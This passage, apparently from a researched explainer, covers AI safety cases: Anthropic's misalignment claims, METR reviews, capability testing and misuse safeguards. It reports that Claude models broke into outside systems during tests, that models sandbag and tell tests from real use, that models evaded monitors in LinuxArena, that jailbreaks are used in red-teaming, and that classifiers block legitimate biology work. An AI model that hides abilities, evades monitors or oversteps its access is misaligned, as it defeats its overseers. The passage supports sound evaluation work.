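4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
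7. The threat modelling is sufficient, which means that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

"Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, so ordinary testing ought to reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. Context-dependent misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists.

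The claims fit together as a sum. Total risk is the risk from naturally arising misalignment through the eight pathways, plus the risk through any other pathway, plus the risk from misalignment that someone has engineered. Claim 7 is meant to make the middle term small and Claim 8 the last one. Anthropic then divides the first term by type of misalignment and breaks each type into three factors:

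risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it exists | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has already seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
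| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Each row is safe if just one of its factors is very small. Known misalignment is common, but Anthropic argues that the forms it has seen do little harm, because the models were trying too hard to complete a task rather than pursuing a hidden goal. Pervasive misalignment could be disastrous, so the argument for that row depends on it being very unlikely to exist.

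### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities, does not appear in the table, but most of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that is supposed to catch it. If models have little of this ability, the absence of observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but it is very weak evidence if they have a lot.

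The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which models did badly at complex reasoning that they did not write down, leaving relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising what they were doing, and picking the right moments to misbehave. In his review of the report, Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now, but he noticed that the argument was circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its argument and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

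As an invented example, suppose Anthropic puts the chance of pervasive misalignment at 1% and expects half of the resulting harm to get past its safeguards. The product is 0.5%. If Claim 1 is false, the chance of undetected misalignment might be 10%, and a model that can evade oversight might get 90% of the harm past the safeguards. The product is then 9%, or 18 times as much. One mistake can therefore weaken several factors at once, even though the formula makes them look like separate layers of protection.

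Claim 3 has a similar problem. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence. It judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned on purpose, "somewhat unlikely" based on a review of how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment. From all four together, it concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four independent sources of moderate evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but these are only partly independent, because the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment are both reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown noticeable signs of misalignment.

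For misalignment inside the company, Claim 5 depends on a harmful model making repeated attempts. Anthropic expects that a model inclined to cause harm would try more than once, often where Anthropic was monitoring, and that Anthropic would notice at least one attempt and could then act in time. This reasoning is sound when attempts are frequent and random. If monitoring catches only 10% of attempts, the chance of missing all of 30 independent attempts is about 4%. But a model that made one well-chosen attempt would have a 90% chance of escaping notice. Claim 5 therefore also depends partly on Claim 1, because choosing the moment well is a covert capability.

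### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz accepted several of the conclusions, including that near-term catastrophic harm is unlikely. But he had expected better arguments for them, and reading the section left him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

He rejected Claim 6. He argued that if a model had pervasive unknown misalignment, Anthropic's understanding of the model must already be badly wrong, and safeguards based on that understanding would probably not work. This seems right, because the third factor in the formula is supposed to be the share of harm left unmitigated if the misalignment exists, and in that case earlier checks have already failed. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", which limits how much this objection weakens its case.

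He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a model's attempts to cause harm, since it had recently been slow to notice some real ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 past transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

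These incidents happened in tests, so they do not directly measure how well Anthropic monitors its internal use of models, but they weaken the assumption that someone would spot serious misbehaviour quickly. Claim 5 requires misbehaviour to be detected in time to prevent harm, which a search months later does not achieve.

Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 7 goes further, because it would apply even if Anthropic had dealt perfectly with all eight pathways. He argued that a developer that prepares for eight listed dangers has not learned how it would cope with a ninth, and compared this to testing a model on questions it had seen in training. He also thought the list focused too much on deliberate sabotage. He saw the damage in the events at OpenAI that led to the break-in at Hugging Face as mostly incidental, done by agents pursuing other ends. Anthropic's threat model leaves out honest mistakes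 and careless code, which he believes can corrupt safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage.

Claim 8 has a related problem. Anthropic argues that a hidden flaw would be hard to engineer and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. But someone might plant a flaw for a smaller purpose, such as commercial advantage, and cause far more harm than they intended.

Total risk is the sum of its parts, so it cannot be smaller than any one of them. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total is at least "low", however good the other arguments are. Anthropic settled on "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments, but suggested that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz found that hard to reconcile with Claim 8 and would have been inclined to say "medium".

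### METR's review and its terms

On October 20, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. The reviewers had begun before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

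According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR had reached a similar verdict a year earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disputed part of the central argument but agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had given METR redacted and unredacted drafts for that review.

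A reviewer's agreement with a safety case's conclusion is stronger evidence for the conclusion than for the company's argument. METR tests frontier models itself, so it may have its own reasons to think that current ones can't yet cause a catastrophe. Its agreement then doesn't show that the company's argument would give the right answer about a more dangerous model. People who read only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its facts, but they have to take most of those facts on trust.

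### The form and the rigour of a safety case

Safety engineers have criticised both individual AI safety cases and the practice as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI developers have adopted the form of the safety case without the rigour that makes it valuable in other fields.

In established industries, engineers do much of the work before anyone writes the argument. They identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate the risks, and decide how reliable each part must be. Carmakers, for example, grade a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether anyone could control the situation. The grade determines how much evidence they need. The safety case is then the argument that the engineers found all the requirements and met them.

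Barrett and colleagues could not find this groundwork in DeepMind's published case, so they attempted some of it themselves. They judged the potential severity high, the exposure possibly high, and the degree of control uncertain. They argue that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for such a system when nobody can inspect its internal workings. They would also want evidence about the developer, including how it makes decisions and controls changes. Aviation and nuclear regulators also require more than product tests.

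A developer could reply that these industries have decades of accident records and well-understood physics, whereas frontier models change every few months. This explains why AI safety cases are weaker but does not fix the weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues instead that this immaturity makes it premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly prove wrong. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests.

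Anthropic's numbered claims are a step in that direction, though words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" are imprecise. Their main benefit so far is that people can disagree about something specific. Mowshowitz could accept Claim 3, reject Claim 7 and explain what followed from each. Barrett and colleagues could point to the sentence about human oversight that DeepMind had not supported. Neither would have been possible if the companies had published only test scores and an assurance that they had considered the risks carefully. Mowshowitz at first doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be worthwhile, but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

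Barrett and colleagues also recommend the format, provided that companies use it to understand a risk rather than to satisfy a requirement. Developers should say which parts of their own case they consider weakest. If they cannot publish some of the evidence, they should give trusted reviewers controlled access to it. Finding time for review may be harder than handling secrecy. The review of DeepMind's case took three months and covered one round of criticism, with no reply from the developer. By comparison, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

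## Testing whether a dangerous ability is absent

One good demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but to prove that the ability is absent, a company has to test the model, see it fail, and argue that better prompts, more attempts or a more skilful user would not have changed the result. Every claim that a model falls below a capability threshold depends on such an argument.

Testers usually choose harmless tasks that the dangerous activity would require, decide beforehand which scores would worry them, and try to get the model to perform as well as it can. They then compare its results with those of skilled people and allow for improvements that users will find later. Mistakes in testing are easy to miss because most produce a reassuringly low score.

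### Tasks that the dangerous activity would require

A proxy task is a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 several proxy tasks in biology. To test whether the model could help with known weapons, Anthropic had it plan how to obtain a pathogen, answer virology questions that included images, and design DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. For new weapons, Anthropic used two harmless problems from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model predicted how RNA sequences would score on an undisclosed measurement and designed sequences to score higher. In the other, it predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would still assemble. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

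Suppose a weapons project has five steps, and a beginner using a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds about 8% of the time. A project can never succeed more often than its hardest step, so if a model almost always fails at a step the project needs, the company has good grounds for ruling out the whole project. Passing a test of one step doesn't show that the model can complete the project, because it may still fail at a step that nobody tested. OpenAI draws the same distinction in its governance framework, and Anthropic describes each of the Dyno problems as "necessary but insufficient".

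The step has to be one the user needs the model for. A model's inability to design DNA doesn't stop a user who can do it without help or pay someone else to. The same step may therefore matter for one kind of attacker but not another, so a company has to choose its proxies with a particular attacker in mind.

High scores are a poor guide to real work, even on harmless tasks. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

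Developers also tend to share proxies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the tests that eight developers had reported. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all used virology questions that SecureBio helped to write, though xAI left out the images. Shared tests make models easier to compare, but a gap in those questions could lead all four companies to miss the same dangerous ability.

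### Cut-offs, effort and margins

A company should set its cut-off before it tests, because it is easy to find reasons to dismiss a worrying score after seeing it. Anthropic publishes the scores it considers notable on each biological test.

| Test | Score that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
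| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens | All five met for one pathogen |
| RNA prediction and design | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 people, with a higher mark at the best person's score | Above the 75th percentile on both |
| Virus shell prediction | Better than a standard specialised model, by reasoning alone | Better |

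Mythos 5.1 reached at least one mark on every test except the DNA test, which Anthropic distrusts and plans to drop. The automated tests therefore did little to show that the model was below CB-2, and Anthropic's verdict depended heavily on the weaknesses human experts found. In an outside review of that verdict, MCNAIR pointed out this dependence on labour-intensive testing and said the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May.

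For the RNA problem, Anthropic found and reported two new ways of scoring that separated recent models better, but it rightly kept the cut-offs on the original scores. A company that can change the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one on which its model looks safe.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Refusals are an obvious obstacle. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse the tests for known weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from the earlier version without harmlessness safeguards. Testers also provide tools, time and encouragement. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on it both with a single uninterrupted attempt and with test software that prompted the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early. ExploitBench also awards up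 to 16 points for progress towards a complete attack, so a model that nearly succeeds scores much higher than one that never gets started. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 in the single-attempt runs.

The model's score of 0.58 on the virology questions would mean little to most readers without the experts' average of 0.221. But comparisons with people depend heavily on the conditions of the test. The 57 people who tried the RNA problem came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and each had two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a powerful processor, and Anthropic ran it eight times. One of the eight runs beat the best person at prediction. Anthropic's cut-offs use the average run, which is a fair measure of what a user should expect from one attempt, but a user who can tell good work from bad can run the model eight times and keep the best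 result.

The last step is to leave a margin for better prompts and tools. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its actual thresholds as an early warning. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the actual threshold.

METR used a margin based on time in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025. It projected performance six months ahead, based on how fast the length of tasks that models could complete had been growing. In METR's original study, that length doubled about every seven months, which would multiply it by 1.8 in six months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which would multiply it by 3.2 over the same period. A margin that was large enough a year or two ago may now be too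 small.

### How much a run of failures proves

A model that fails a task ten times out of ten might be incapable of it, or might succeed one time in twenty. Statistics can put an upper limit on its success rate.

If the model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to keep every value of p for which such a run of failures has at least a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

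p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Practically 100% |
| 38 | 7.6% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |

For more than about 30 attempts, 3 divided by n gives nearly the same answer. The last column shows why a small success rate may still matter. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will seem incapable to someone who watches a few attempts, but someone who runs it 100 times will probably get at least one success. For the chance of any success in 100 attempts to be 5%, the success rate would have to be about 0.05%, and testers would need to see around 5,800 failures in a row to establish that.

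A 1% success rate is a much bigger problem for a claim that a model can't hack than for a claim that it can't help someone grow a virus. An attacker trying to break into a computer can run hundreds of attempts cheaply and will usually know at once when one has worked. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may spend weeks finding out that it was wrong.

The formula depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the attempts are independent. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it tended to converge on the same design however they prompted it, and 300 attempts that use the same flawed design provide little more information than one. Or suppose testers give a model ten tasks and run each 30 times. If the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the 300 failures count as only ten, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

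The formula also assumes that the tasks represent the real activity. A 1% bound from a set of tidy software puzzles doesn't carry over to a real company's network, where the model may find a weakness that no puzzle included. More failures on the same puzzles would not make it apply there. The bound also covers only the model as tested, with the prompts and tools the testers used.

### Trials with people

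Most biological thresholds concern what a person could do with a model, so the most direct test is to give the model to some people and withhold it from others. This test measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. In an uplift trial, researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so differences in talent should roughly even out.

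A control group is important because people are bad at judging how much a model has helped them. In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. They may have been right, but every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how well a team would have done without it.

A trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4 influenced the first precautionary designation. Small groups of participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while another group also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points, which is an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would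 keep the risk acceptable. But if both averages are off by their full margins in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model exceeded the threshold.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work, not just plan it. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless versions of the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had objectives and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols. The AI group could use the best models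 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

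The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some weaker evidence favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, against 55.3% of the control group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Overall, the trial provides decent evidence against a huge effect in the summer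 of 2025, but little evidence against a moderate one.

Opus 4 more than doubled scores in Anthropic's trial, but a group with access to it gained little in the laboratory trial. Both results can be right, because the trials tested different tasks. Anthropic's trial was about obtaining materials, which the laboratory trial left out. Language models are good at writing plans, but keeping cells alive is largely a matter of watching and practising, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A company that ran only one of these trials could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the whole project.

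Trials like this are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released stronger models by then. Trials on a computer are quicker to repeat, but they can't show whether a beginner can keep cells alive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one such trial. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one coding task each.

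### Why a low score may be wrong

A tester who sees a low score should first suspect weak elicitation. Transcripts sometimes reveal it, because they show the model refusing or stopping early. Even the version of Mythos 5.1 without harmlessness safeguards refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, although Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions. Another sign is a score that keeps rising when testers give the model more time or information. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure of the RNA problem when Anthropic gave it 24 hours of tool use instead of two and let it read eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, so the two-hour score was not the model's limit.

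Disagreement among testers is a third clue. Two chemists who probed Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while another gave it zero. They may have had different standards, or some may have known how to get more out of the model. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, which suggests that test results depend partly on the tester's skill.

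Hong and colleagues saw something similar with beginners. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, though sick cells are an obvious thing to photograph and ask about. The researchers suspect that more proficient users would have got more help. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so encouraging everyone to use AI more might not have changed much.

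Sandbagging is more troubling than weak elicitation, because better prompts may not fix it. Testers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. They can also train the model briefly on the task. If its score rises far more than so little training could explain, it probably already had the ability. Outside testers often can't do this themselves. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not missed any elicitation techniques and that there was no reason to think the model was especially prone to hiding its abilities.

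Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. This is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught it, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks unnoticed. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can misbehave without a monitoring model noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time against a weaker monitor. These rates are fairly low, and a model that can hide something when told to may have no inclination to do so. But they are high enough that finding no sandbagging is not conclusive evidence that there was none.

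A model can only time its underperformance well if it knows when it is being tested. DeepMind's 2025 tests found no concerning level of such awareness, but by February 2026 Anthropic's analyses suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Opus 4.6 also mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, which would normally look like an improvement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz predicted that later models would recognise tests better and mention them less, sometimes strategically and sometimes because it was too obvious to need saying. He agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much.

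Evaluation awareness matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour, because a model that knows it is being tested may try harder, as students usually do in exams. It becomes a problem for a below-threshold claim if the model also has some reason to fail. Comparing test scores with ordinary work is a useful check. If a model fails at laboratory planning in tests but does it well for paying customers, either it is sandbagging or the test is bad.

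Bad tests are probably the most common problem. In Anthropic's DNA screening test, automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. A low score may therefore mean the model found a solution the grader did not expect. Experts can check for this by reviewing the answers by hand or, where it is safe, trying them in a laboratory.

The people who choose the proxies can also be wrong about which steps are hard. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high. But the researchers had also expected cell culture to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the control group managed it on their own. A company that had used cell culture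 as its necessary step would have relied on a much weaker barrier than it expected.

### When the tests become too easy

A test can establish an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. If the model solves nearly everything, the testers learn only that it is at least that good, and a company can't use the score to claim that the model is no better.

METR's time horizons show this happening. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes an expert, then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve shows a success rate near 100% for short tasks that falls as tasks get longer. If the model fails only a few of the longest tasks, many different curves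 fit almost equally well, and some don't fall to 50% until task lengths far beyond any METR has tested.

Anticipating the problem, METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the collection. She had predicted in January that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were as long as the estimated horizon of the later Claude Mythos Preview.

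| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 880 |

A claim that a model's ability is below a threshold depends on the upper end of the interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, so the measurement ruled out almost nothing.

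These intervals also treat the human times as exact, which they aren't. In November 2026, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task, and taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So METR's figures are a good guide to how fast models are improving, but a weaker basis for claims about how capable a particular model is.

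An hour of human work is also not a constant unit of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin that assumes steady growth in task length could be too small if there is also a range of longer tasks over which difficulty barely rises, and there is little data on longer tasks.

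In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. If the model had failed them all, METR could have put the model's success rate on such tasks below about 7.6%, under the usual assumptions. Instead, the model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR reported that it could not bound the model's abilities with these tasks and would need to develop more hard ones.

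METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also considered the general trend and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, both of which suggested that the model was a normal step forward. This is a reasonable way to judge, but it works only while progress stays on trend. The trend would not help identify a model that was a sudden leap ahead, which is the kind of model an upper bound is most needed to catch. METR wanted more time, tests and information before it could be more confident.

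On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR also added tasks that require judgement and have answers a computer can't simply check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI ability, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

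The best models still fail some tasks, and testers can use these failures to argue that some abilities are missing. But experts have to grade this kind of work by hand, which makes it hard to collect hundreds of attempts. A model that produced ten useless designs in a row could still have a success rate of 26%. A laboratory would find a model useful even if only one design in four was good, as long as someone had time to review them all.

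## Showing that safeguards are adequate

Once a company accepts that a model may have a dangerous ability, it has to show that people who try to misuse the model will fail, or will gain too little to be worth the effort. This adequacy claim is about the whole product, because whether a model is safe enough depends on the safeguards around it.

Attackers learn from each other and keep trying, so a safeguard that works at first may fail later even if nobody has changed it. A claim that safeguards are adequate is therefore partly a promise about what the company will do after release.

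The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. First, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, and has outsiders produce or check some of that evidence. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, because new ways round the safeguards will appear. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, and writes down why. The institute wants third parties to criticise this justification, and sees value in publishing it with redactions. It leaves the required level of protection to the developer, so two companies could follow all five steps and accept very different risks.

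### The layers and their evidence

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It is the easiest layer to test because a developer can send the model thousands of prompts and count the failures. Without any outer filters, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to OpenAI's most severe biology prompts. A model may do well on a fixed set of prompts only because it has trained on similar ones, so OpenAI took half of its jailbreak prompts from an attacking model not used in training.

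Fixed prompts can also exaggerate progress. Astra refused far more of the cyber jailbreak prompts than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did, partly because OpenAI had told its attacking models to write prompts that would beat earlier GPT models.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen conversations. OpenAI uses a fast one to pick out anything about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower one to reason about whether to block the answer. Some classifiers read the model's activations, the patterns of numbers inside it as it works, and can pause an answer partway through. A developer can measure how much harmful material the classifiers catch and how much harmless material they block. The developer also has to show that the classifiers screen every product.

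Account checks make it harder for a banned user to return, and vetted access gives trusted professionals fewer restrictions. A developer can test these measures by paying people to try to get past the identity checks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding expert judgement about methods that testers could not legally try.

After release, a company can look for patterns across many conversations, ban accounts and pay people who report jailbreaks. It can test these measures by planting fake misuse and timing its response. A lack of detected misuse is weak evidence that the safeguards are adequate, because the monitoring may have missed some.

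The other layers of safeguards depend on protecting the model's weights, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those layers. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra, restricts outgoing network traffic and watches for attempts to copy the weights. Security audits and simulated break-ins can test such measures, but companies publish few details that might help a thief. The AI Security Institute's principles do not cover theft, so a company could follow them closely and still have a serious gap in its protection against it.

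### From an attack exercise to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues work through a complete adequacy argument for an imaginary developer. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument therefore needs a separate claim that the model adds no risk by any other route, such as helping a well-funded group. OpenAI assumed a wider range of attackers for Astra's cyber safeguards, from small operations to well-resourced ones. Its scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

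In the exercise described by Clymer and colleagues, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people who attack the system to test it) tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. It then plots the number of requests each tester has got answered against the hours spent. The red team should be more skilled than the novice attackers it represents, at least as well equipped, and have good reason to succeed. Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer lets banned testers continue and adds the time a real attacker would have lost to their hours.

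The next step is to ask whether that much effort would deter an attacker. As an invented example, suppose a weapons project takes a novice 40 weeks without AI and 25 weeks with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes five weeks, the novice still saves ten. If it takes 20 weeks, the novice would finish sooner without the model. To estimate the extra harm to expect from releasing the model, Clymer and colleagues combine estimates like these with a distribution of how long novices are willing to keep trying. Some inputs come from expert surveys, and there are few real cases to check them against, so the final number is less certain than the method makes it look, but the calculation still shows which guesses affect it most.

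Safeguards also stop legitimate work. Suppose a service handles a million biology conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 malicious conversations and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A looser setting that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.1% would block about 9,000 fewer legitimate conversations but let through ten malicious ones instead of one.

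Astra's results show a similar trade-off. In SecureBio's tests, a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The harmful requests it didn't refuse are not all equally worrying, since SecureBio has found that models' answers can differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

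Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, explaining that the alternative was to hold back the model until the company had made much more progress on safeguards. One drawback of the earlier release was therefore that the classifier blocked some work by biologists.

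Expert testers can have privileged information about the safeguards, while a public bounty brings in more people and ideas. Both expert testing and bounties should continue after release, because the number of real attackers will grow. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

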